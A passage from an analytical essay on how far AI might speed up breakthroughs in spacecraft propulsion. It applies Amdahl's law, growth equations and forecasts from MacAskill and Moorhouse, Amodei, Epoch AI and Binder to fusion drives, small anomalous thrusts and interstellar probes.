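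Automated systems may also be held back by the way they judge ideas. Many score a hypothesis by how well it agrees with established results or by whether it passes a simulated peer review. A radical theory would probably do badly on both. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a first-hand account of research with AI, the writer complains that some systems ran hundreds or thousands of trials and then defined the best one as interesting.

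Physicists who use current models see similar weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues find them poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, the models tend to focus on details that people find dull. Sous thinks the hardest part of physics is knowing what to ignore. In 1983, Robert Laughlin was studying a system with far too many interacting electrons for any computer to handle directly, so he guessed the overall form of the solution and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify their impressions, and they don't make predictions about future AI.

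We can't infer much from the cholera and orbit examples about systems that have read most of physics. The orbit model saw only orbits, and the cholera example applies to a model trained only on Farr's tables. A language model also reads rival explanations. In 1849, John Snow published his theory that cholera spreads through water, so a model trained on the medical writing of the time could have compared his theory with Farr's and suggested a test.

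AI can also learn without copying people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and found strategies that surprised grandmasters. Djajadikerta replies that a chess game has a clear winner, whereas nobody knows how to score a new scientific framework. One possible measure is simplicity. A program called AI Feynman searches for the simplest equation that fits a set of data, and it recovered all 100 test equations drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. But people had already cleaned the data and chosen the variables, steps that often require a new concept.

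Jedlička (2026) goes further than most in *Quo Vadis?*, arguing that people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution to a discovery. In some projects, they can be left only to set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. This is hard to use as evidence that AI can make conceptual advances, because its ability to set the objective is part of what is in dispute. The fusion conjecture provides mixed evidence. Astra found a strikingly simple solution that experts had missed, but Grad had posed the question in 1967, and the equations were even older.

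A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it came up with special relativity. It would be hard to give the model enough text to become a capable physicist while keeping out later ideas, which could slip in through the wording of the questions, for example. Success would be strong evidence that AI can make conceptual advances, but failure would be harder to interpret because nearly all physicists of the time failed too.

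The limitations of today's models are also weak evidence about superhuman AI. If forming new concepts turns out to be very hard for AI, superhuman AI may arrive later. But a system could count as superhuman and be worse than people at forming concepts, since it has to outperform them only at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters who expect AI to discover new propulsion physics should say whether they assume it can form new concepts. Those who expect only fusion rockets or laser sails have little need to, because engineers already know the relevant physical laws.

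### When rival theories fit the same data

Even an AI with excellent ideas could get stuck if two theories both fit every observation so far. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether but proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein dropped the ether and assumed that the speed of light is the same for all observers in steady motion. Djajadikerta notes that both theories initially explained the known data about equally well.

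Bayes' rule shows how far data can settle such a contest. For two theories, A and B,

odds of B after the data = odds of B before × P(data | B) / P(data | A)

Suppose a physicist gives theory B a 1% chance of being right and theory A the other 99%. If the data are 20 times as likely under B as under A, B's chance rises to about 17%. If the data are equally likely under both, B's chance stays at 1%, no matter how much data there is or how well an AI analyses it. The physicist could still prefer one theory for its simplicity, but the starting odds should already include that preference.

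Existing data can sometimes decide between theories once someone works out what a new theory predicts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds per century. AI could make this kind of progress very quickly by checking each new theory against a century of archived measurements.

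General relativity also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's theory suggests. Nobody had measured the bending precisely enough to tell which prediction was right, so physicists had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919. A more intelligent Einstein could not have settled the question with the data available in 1915.

Having more theories would make new observations more valuable. If an AI proposed 10,000 wrong theories to explain a puzzling measurement, and each had a 0.1% chance of fitting it by luck, about ten would fit. That measurement alone would not distinguish a correct theory from those ten. The AI could eliminate some by checking other records, but checking their predictions against new observations would be a much better test, because nobody could have adjusted the theories to match results that did not yet exist.

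If two theories agree about every possible observation, they agree about whether an engine works, so engineers can use either. It is harder to choose between theories that differ only in predictions nobody has tested. Suppose a new theory predicts that a sealed cavity produces a thousandth of the thrust of a light beam with the same power. The Dresden team found that any real thrust from the EmDrive was weaker than a light beam's, which is compatible with both this theory and ordinary physics. The effect would be useless for propulsion at that strength, but the theory might predict that it grows enormously in a stronger magnetic field. An AI could calculate how strong the field would have to be and design the test, but someone would still have to build the magnet.

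## How much experiments and construction limit the speed-up

An AI might work out in a second how strong that magnet had to be, and then wait a year for engineers to build it. The more of a programme's time goes into building and testing, the less it gains from faster thinking. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the size of that gain.

### Amdahl's law for research

Suppose a research programme would take a time T without AI, and AI speeds up a fraction f of that time by a factor of s. The faster part now takes fT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

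speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

For example, an engine might take 40 years to develop, with 30% of that time spent on thinking and 70% on construction and experiments.

| What AI speeds up | Thinking | Physical work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 28 years | 40 years | 1 |
| Thinking, 100 times | 0.12 years | 28 years | 28.1 years | 1.4 |
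| Thinking, 100 times; physical work, twice | 0.12 years | 14 years | 14.1 years | 2.8 |
| Thinking, 100 times; physical work, 25 times | 0.12 years | 1.12 years | 1.24 years | 32 |

Cutting the thinking from 12 years to about six weeks speeds up the engine's development by a factor of only 1.42. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.43. From there, doubling the pace of physical work helps far more than any further gain in intelligence that affects only the thinking.

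Even a short step that can't be shortened greatly reduces the overall speed-up once everything else is fast. If two of the 28 years of physical work are an unavoidable wait, the programme in the bottom row takes 3.2 years instead of 1.24, and the speed-up drops from 32 to about 13.

The fractions have to be shares of calendar time, not working hours. If theorists do their calculations while technicians are still building the hardware, faster calculations don't finish the project any sooner.

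Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. For the sake of argument, he guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow a speed-up of at most ten times, and 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, which would allow at most about 1.4 times. Aircraft makers have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and set up new production lines. Most of that applies to spacecraft engines too. Duraisamy warns that the proportions could change if AI crossed some threshold.

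People may also use faster thinking to do more, instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law that describes this effect in computing. A propulsion team might study 1,000 designs in the time it once needed for ten. That brings the engine closer only if the best of the 1,000 is better than the best of the ten or needs less testing.

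### Where the factors of 100 and 25 come from

The two highest factors in the table come from biomedicine. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* Most were either below 3 or far higher, above 50 for thinking tasks and above 10 for physical ones. They estimated a factor of 2 for current AI. For a future AI that does expert-level research with little or no supervision, they chose 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work. They consider these choices conservative because some of the reported figures were higher.

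One of the systems behind the factor of 100 wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in eight minutes. Human editors take 10 to 40 hours, so the system was 75 to 300 times as fast. Another took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, which takes bioinformatics facilities 10 to 12 hours. In the laboratory, a chemistry robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. They would have taken 344 days by hand, at half a day each, or about 40 times as long. But another robotic system needed 72 hours to make a set of 20 compounds that took 120 hours by hand, a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

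Hebenstreit and colleagues then applied the factors to an imaginary three-year project, using this formula:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

The project has 24 months of thinking and 12 months of physical work, including three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. With the highest speed-up factors, the thinking takes 0.24 months and the other nine months of physical work take 0.36 months. The three-month wait doesn't shrink, so the whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. Waiting rises from 8% of the project's time to 83%.

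They also asked eight biomedical researchers whether the highest factors were plausible for projects those researchers had led. Seven of the eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought 100 was too high. The eight know well what slowed their own work, but they are a tiny sample and have no special insight into future AI.

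There are stronger reasons to doubt that the factors apply to engines. Most of the evidence concerns single tasks, and the gains for entire projects are much smaller. One company reported getting from an initial discovery to a drug candidate for lung scarring in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years, which is three to four times as fast.

Much of the chemistry robot's advantage also came from handling 16 samples at once and working through the night. Few organisations could afford 16 test stands for nuclear rockets. Laboratory robots repeat standard movements with standard containers, while an engine prototype needs parts that nobody has made before. A failed engine test may destroy the stand. Thinking also took up a smaller share of the engine programme above, at 30%, compared with two-thirds of the imaginary project and 73% of the researchers' real ones.

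Engines may be easier to speed up in one respect, because engineers don't have to wait for cells to divide. So the factor of 25 could be too low for some parts of an engine programme, such as machining small components. It could be far too high for others. The factor is an assumption made for a scenario and isn't a physical limit.

### What scientists report today

Experiments already seem to be limiting what scientists gain from AI. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. If those hours come out of a 40-hour week, work that used to take 40 hours now takes about 33, which makes it about 1.2 times as fast.

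Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

The backlog may be growing because AI supplies more ideas, even if scientists are testing as many as before. Some of the extra ideas may not be worth testing. The survey also relied on people's own estimates, and its online panels may have attracted frequent users of AI.

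Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. How hard it is to check depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but biologists have to make a protein to find out whether it does what an AI predicted. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

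Usage records suggest a similar divide. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. As PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) summarises the results, scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI was theoretically least able to do, which included most physical tasks. The report also modelled how much research output could rise. In its scenarios, which are not forecasts, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with today's AI, and rise up to 15 or 16 times if AI automated every non-physical stage. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, a maximum of 16 times would mean that physical work took only about 6% of the time in those fields. The imaginary engine programme, where physical work takes 70% of the time, could speed up by at most about 1.4 times.

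### Weak links in the economy

An engine programme also depends on the rest of the economy for its metals, electronics and electricity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks, the "weak links", hold back total output. How much they hold it back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. When it is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

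Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, so if AI took over half of their tasks, s would be one-third. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, output would then rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5, it would rise by 50%, the same as Amdahl's law gives for infinitely fast AI doing a third of the work. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple. Choosing 0.3 is therefore more pessimistic than Amdahl's law. The calculation also holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out anything the replaced workers could contribute elsewhere.

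In the full model, automation gradually spreads and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rose from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 was 13% above its old trend. When they assumed that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth was close to 10% a year by 2040, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this mainly shows that the model is unrealistic once nothing limits growth.

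These figures are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated their tasks in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement". On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote a gain of 19% after 40 years, apparently from an earlier draft.

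Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones considers, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The 13% figure is a poor guide to superhuman AI because it assumes that automation continues much as before.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, so the largest gains come late. The same is true of the engine programme. Speeding up the thinking a hundredfold made the programme only 1.4 times faster, and it became 32 times faster only when the physical work was fast too. An AI company could therefore have spectacular success in theoretical physics for years before the expected date of a working engine changed much.

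### Working around slow experiments

Amdahl's law treats the list of physical tasks as fixed, but a better thinker might shorten it. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superhuman AI, makes this argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. The page concedes that minds that think a thousand times faster than people won't produce technology a thousand times faster, because they sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that they would notice that waiting was their main problem and work on reducing it.

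Superhuman AI could shorten the experimental work. It might find that old data already contain the answer, or replace a slow test with a quick one that is almost as reliable. It could run many rough tests side by side, or combine several questions in one complicated test and separate the results afterwards. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whichever answer is right.

A simple formula shows how much these tricks could achieve together:

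testing time = (number of tests / tests run at once) × time per test

Suppose an engine needs 40 tests of six months each, one after another, which takes 20 years. Now suppose simulation makes half of them unnecessary, engineers run the remaining 20 four at a time, and a better design cuts each test to three months. Testing then takes 15 months, which is 16 times as fast, although no single improvement is larger than fourfold. However, engineers need four sets of equipment, and no test can depend on the result of another running at the same time.

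AI could also choose better designs to test, which might matter even more. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that when ideas are plentiful, research systems have to choose which ones to test in the laboratory, based on how plausible each one is, how much the test costs, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory can test ten designs a year and 1% of all candidates work. If it picks designs at random, it has about a 10% chance each year of finding one that works. If AI can pick designs that each have a 10% chance of working, the yearly chance rises to about 65% with the same number of tests.

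Agrawal and colleagues include this kind of gain in their model of science, which multiplies the productivity of four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling the productivity of any stage doubles the output, whereas under Amdahl's law each further improvement in the same stage adds less. Both can be right, because Amdahl's law deals with the time that thinking takes, while the model also includes the quality of its results. The gain from better choices still has a limit. If one test in ten already succeeds, perfect choices can make testing at most ten times as productive.

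The website's historical examples give the reply only moderate support. The Human Genome Project, which read about 92% of the human DNA sequence, was scheduled to take 15 years. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. That shows how much a project can speed up along the way, but the project still took 13 years. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to do in parallel, because it consists of a vast number of similar small tasks.

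Another example is the eight-year wait to test general relativity on new data. According to the website, the wait did not matter because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit, and clocks on satellites could have tested it in less than a day. But in 1915 the first satellite was still 42 years away. A quick experiment often depends on equipment that took a long time to develop.

Space probes are a better example for propulsion. Programmers experiment constantly because they can fix a failure within minutes. A failed probe sets engineers back years, so they think much longer before launch and fit in as many experiments as they can. Abundant superhuman thinking would let them take this approach much further, though how far depends on the engine.

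### A fusion drive

The physics of fusion is well understood, so simulation should be able to replace many experiments. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a tokamak called SPARC. Google DeepMind's simulator, TORAX, calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of the ring-shaped plasma. Engineers can use it to run millions of virtual experiments before they switch SPARC on, so that they can start with the settings most likely to work.

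AI can also control a tokamak's magnets. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and it held plasmas in complex shapes on a real machine. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems are studying whether a similar controller could spread the heat of SPARC's plasma so that it doesn't damage the wall.

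The announcement gives no figure for how much sooner SPARC will work. A manager at Commonwealth says TORAX saved "countless hours" of setting up and running simulations, which is time spent thinking rather than building. Google has also invested in Commonwealth, so neither company is a neutral judge. The team plans to check TORAX against data from past tokamaks and to adjust its plans once SPARC produces data. Even after millions of virtual experiments, a real one is still needed because the simulator may leave something out.

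Besides plasma experiments, fusion engines would require some slow tests of materials, because most fusion fuels release neutrons that gradually damage the surrounding metal. To learn how five years in an engine would affect a wall, engineers could leave a sample in a similar engine for five years, or expose it to a neutron source ten times as strong for six months. The reply relies on shortcuts like the stronger source. But engineers would have to build that source, and they would still need some slow tests to find out how far to trust the quick ones, because metal can respond differently when the damage arrives faster.

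Prototypes would probably take the most time. Suppose human engineers would build four, one after another, and each would take five years. If simulation made two of them unnecessary and AI halved the time for the others, the 20 years would shrink to five. That speed-up of four would be very valuable, but it is far below 25. To reach 25, AI would have to get from the first drawing to a flightworthy engine in less than ten months, including the time to make superconducting magnets and get permission to operate a reactor.

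### A very small thrust

New physics might first appear as a tiny unexplained force, like the one Eagleworks thought it had measured in the EmDrive. Tracking down the errors took about six years. The equipment was small and fairly cheap, which makes this the easiest of the three cases for a clever experimenter to speed up.

Suppose the thrust is a tenth as large as the random error in a single measurement. Averaging n measurements shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so reducing it to a fifth of the thrust takes (5 × 10)² = 2,500 measurements. At an hour each, these would take 104 days on one thrust balance running day and night, or about ten days on ten balances. An AI with a modest budget could easily make the measurements much faster by using more balances.

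Building more copies of the same balance doesn't reveal an error that they all share. Ten copies of the Dresden balance, each with the same warping mount, would all have produced the same false thrust. To expose such an error, experimenters have to suspect the right part and then change the equipment.

Here an AI could combine several questions in one experiment. If there are five possible sources of error, such as the mount, the cables and the surrounding magnetic field, and each has two versions, there are 32 combinations. If experimenters measure each combination once, every measurement provides information about all five sources, because each source is in one version for 16 measurements and in the other for the remaining 16. Changing one source at a time would take 96 measurements to estimate all five effects just as well. The combined method also shows whether two sources interact, which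 changing one at a time can miss.

An AI might have settled the EmDrive question in months if it had started with a full list of suspected error sources and used several different thrust balances. It would still have needed people or robots to build the balances, and each test would have had to wait for the cavity to warm up and cool down. An error that neither humans nor the AI had thought of would have required another round of tests. If the thrust had been real, engineers would still have had to develop an engine after confirming it.

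### A flight to another star

For an interstellar probe, construction and travel matter more than experiments. Breakthrough Starshot's design needs about 100 million lasers. A factory that made 10,000 a day would take 27 years to supply them, and 100 such factories would take 100 days. This kind of construction is easy to do in parallel, if someone can pay for it. But if building the factories takes two years, the laser array will take more than two years however many factories there are, and going faster would require a quicker way to build them.

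Some of the tests could be quick. A probe moving at a fifth of light speed would hit thin interstellar gas, mostly hydrogen, for about two decades. Many particle accelerators can fire protons at that speed, and a strong beam could deliver the whole journey's dose to a sample of sail in days. Dust impacts are harder to test, because laboratory accelerators bring grains to only about 100 km/s, and the probe would hit them at 60,000 km/s. Once the laser existed, though, engineers could launch test sails within the solar system. At a fifth of light speed, a sail would pass Neptune's orbit in less than a day, and its signal would take about four hours to return.

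AI has much less room to shorten the journey itself. At a fifth of light speed, a probe takes about 22 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and its first pictures take another 4.4 years to get back. If developing the probe takes 40 years without AI, the pictures arrive after about 66 years. Even if AI developed the same probe instantly, they would still take 26 years to arrive, so the speed-up would be at most a factor of 2.5. Amdahl's law applies again here, because AI can't make the flight faster.

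An AI could overcome that limit by designing a faster probe. At 90% of light speed, the flight and the return signal together take a little over nine years. But no probe slower than light can reach even the nearest star and report back in less than about 8.5 years.

Whether this wait matters depends on the milestone. A forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft, like Cotra's, comes true as soon as a craft reaches that speed, and a very light sail could do so in minutes. But a forecast that we will have pictures from another star within five years of building the first superhuman AI is false unless something travels faster than light or a probe is already on its way.

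## Estimating how many years AI would save

Engines rarely appear in forecasts of AI's effect on technology. Most are estimates of how many years of ordinary progress the world would make in a short time, averaged over all technology or one large field. Converting such an average into years saved on a particular engine requires several more assumptions.

### A century in a decade

The most detailed general forecast is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. If the century after 1925 had gone that fast, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

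The decade begins around when AI systems can together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power available for running AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. In the conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year, which still multiplies AI's research effort by about ten million over the decade, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

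More effort brings less than proportionally more progress, for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and the easiest ideas run out first. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually improves at a steady rate of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

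For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort (S) first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Researchers then use up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it has to increase about 1,000-fold. They calculate that a ten-million-fold increase would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

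The conclusion doesn't depend on a precise forecast of AI's growth. Even if research effort grew only ten-thousand-fold, the same equation would give about 125 years of progress.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

So far, the equation treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs such as laboratory equipment, P:

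S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They chose 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the amount of thinking has to jump about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. By the end of the decade, it has to be about 7,400 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it has to be 10,000 times as large, which is still far below ten million.

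The form of this equation matters much more than the 70/30 split. Every tenfold increase in thinking raises S fivefold, even if nobody builds another laboratory, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, if 30% of research time is physical work that AI can't shorten, research can go at most 3.3 times as fast, so the decade brings at most 33 years of progress. That limit is too strict if AI can choose better experiments. But the equation for S implies that a single laboratory could support unlimited progress, which is hard to believe of a field that has to build and test engines.

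In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less generous version, which they credit to Phil Trammell. AI researchers first take on the work they can do in parallel. As their number grows, more of the remaining work consists of experiments that must happen one after another, so each extra researcher helps less. In this version, technology's growth rate depends on the logarithm of S. After a ten-million-fold increase in effort, technology would be improving by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal pace, but it would reach that pace only at the end of the decade. The average over the ten years would be about seven times normal, which amounts to 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

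### A forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a narrower prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years.

His argument rests on how biologists make discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise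 they could use it to edit genes.

Some propulsion research may have similar gaps. Landreman's simple counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, for instance, used ingredients that had been available for decades. But an overlooked formula is much further from a working engine than CRISPR was from a useful laboratory tool. Amodei himself names particle physics as a field where greater intelligence might not help much. Physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them, so a superhuman AI might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A search for new propulsion physics could easily run into the same shortage of data.

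Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if some of the work involves an unavoidable delay. Suppose experiments and equipment add a fixed delay of five years, and AI otherwise makes 200 years of progress per year. Then 1,000 years of progress takes ten years, which is 100 times faster, but 100 years of progress takes five and a half years, which is only about 18 times faster. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, questions how anyone could be confident that most of these delays can't be shortened or avoided.

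Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about what superhuman AI could achieve. They expect it to offset much of the growing effort that research requires. For example, chip progress has required an 18-fold increase in researchers since the early 1970s, and a company with enough computers could multiply its AI researchers by that much within hours or weeks. But they apply this only to the thinking part of research. They consider it impossible to say today whether superhuman AI would "unlock fusion power". Forecasts based on current test scores soon become very uncertain, and theory mostly rules out perfect performance, which engineers don't need. Computers play chess extremely well, for example, even though none will ever play it provably perfectly.

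### Why an average says little about one engine

MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to the problem of slow experiments by arguing that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no advances, they argue, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to amount to a century of progress.

This defence makes their forecast less informative about propulsion. Suppose technology consists of ten equally important fields, and nine of them make 110 years of progress in a decade. The average is then 100 years even if propulsion makes only the ten years of progress it would have made without AI.

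Even a century's worth of progress in propulsion might not include the hypothetical engine from the first section. Human researchers had a 50% chance of building it by 2140, 114 years from now. If AI made all propulsion research ten times as fast from today, the chance would reach 50% after about 11 years. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that AI would bring a century's worth of progress in a decade, and that propulsion would keep up with the average, without the engine appearing in that decade.

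Economic growth is no better a guide. Epoch AI points out that even if we knew AI would make the world economy a hundred times larger, we still wouldn't know whether people had spread to other stars. Because of how economists measure real GDP, it could even fall during full automation and what people would ordinarily call explosive growth.

### Starting from the technology

Epoch AI proposes working in the other direction, in three steps:

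1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of light speed.
2. State what the AI is like, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what machines they control.
3. Work out how much time, or how many resources, such an AI would need to build it.

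The forecaster can then vary the assumptions in the second step and see how much the estimate changes. For a laser-pushed sail, the definition of a breakthrough might be a one-gram craft that reaches a tenth of light speed and sends back a signal to prove it. Requiring a 1,000-tonne ship instead would give a very different estimate.

Earlier examples of exploratory engineering, such as Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculations, did much of this without any assumptions about AI. Another example is Arthur C. Clarke's plan for three satellites at fixed points above the equator, which would relay radio, television and telephone calls to almost the whole world. Clarke proposed it about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

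In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg combined a self-copying probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They concluded that humanity could probably launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe, and Epoch AI describes the wait as a matter of decades. It is too early to count this as a success or a failure.

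### Solar panels that build more solar panels

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has come closest to following Epoch AI's procedure. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026) assumes abundant robot labour and examines how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. This time limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow.

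Binder calculates that today's large solar farms take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them. The proposed replacement is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It would last one year instead of 25, which would be enough in such a fast-growing economy because the film would generate the energy to build its successors long before it wore out. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once Binder includes the factories and production delays, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days.

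Growth like this could make enormous lasers much easier to power. Starting from one gigawatt and doubling every 16 days, these panels would reach the 150 terawatts needed to push a 1,000-tonne ship after about 17 doublings, or nine months. The panels would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain, although Binder thinks iodine could come from seawater and other designs could do without caesium.

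The 16 days is also a limit set by energy, and something else could slow growth first. Binder suspects robots and computer chips might, because they require longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. The design uses a type of solar cell that no one yet makes on a large scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also gives a slower figure, in which a fully automated economy doubles its output about once a year without new breakthroughs. At that rate, the world's power supply would grow eightfold in three years. Neither figure includes the time needed to develop and build the laser.

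*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Most exploratory engineering has the same limitation. A sound design shows what people or AIs could build if they tried, but not whether anyone will pay for it or what will go wrong.

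### How good is the track record?

Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful, but admits that it selected these examples to make its point and that the failures might look much worse. Two successes would be an excellent record out of four attempts, but not out of 200. To estimate the actual success rate, someone would have to list the studies before checking how they turned out.

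Such a list would include Project Daedalus. In the 1970s, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion-powered probe that would reach about 12% of light speed, using fuel mined from Jupiter's atmosphere. Half a century later, nobody has built its engine, but that doesn't show the design was wrong. A study that claims only that something is possible is very hard to refute.

Epoch AI also argues that these studies have an easier task than most forecasts, because they only have to show a plausible route to a technology, not when it will exist. That is a reasonable defence of exploratory engineering, but an estimate of years saved needs dates. Tsiolkovsky was right about liquid propellants, but he could not have predicted from his equation that the first rocket would reach space in 1944.

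Another objection is that we can't predict what a superhuman AI would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by studying AIs that only match human experts, since smarter ones should do at least as well. This gives only an upper limit on how long superhuman AI would take. If expert-level AIs would need 50 years to build a fusion rocket, superhuman AI should need no more than 50, but it might need only two.

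### An illustrative estimate

A simple model shows how the different assumptions combine. Suppose human researchers have a constant hazard rate, h, of 1% a year for some breakthrough engine. Their average wait is 1/h, or 100 years. If AI multiplies the hazard rate by m, the average wait falls to 1/(mh). The average number of years saved is therefore

(1/h) × (1 − 1/m)

and the chance of getting the engine within t years is

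1 − e^(−mht)

We can use two speed-ups from the previous section's imaginary engine programme as values for m. The programme ran about 3 times as fast when AI doubled the pace of physical work, and about 30 times as fast when AI made that work 25 times faster.

| | Human researchers | AI, m = 3 | AI, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 100 years | 33 years | 3 years |
| Average years saved | – | 67 | 97 |
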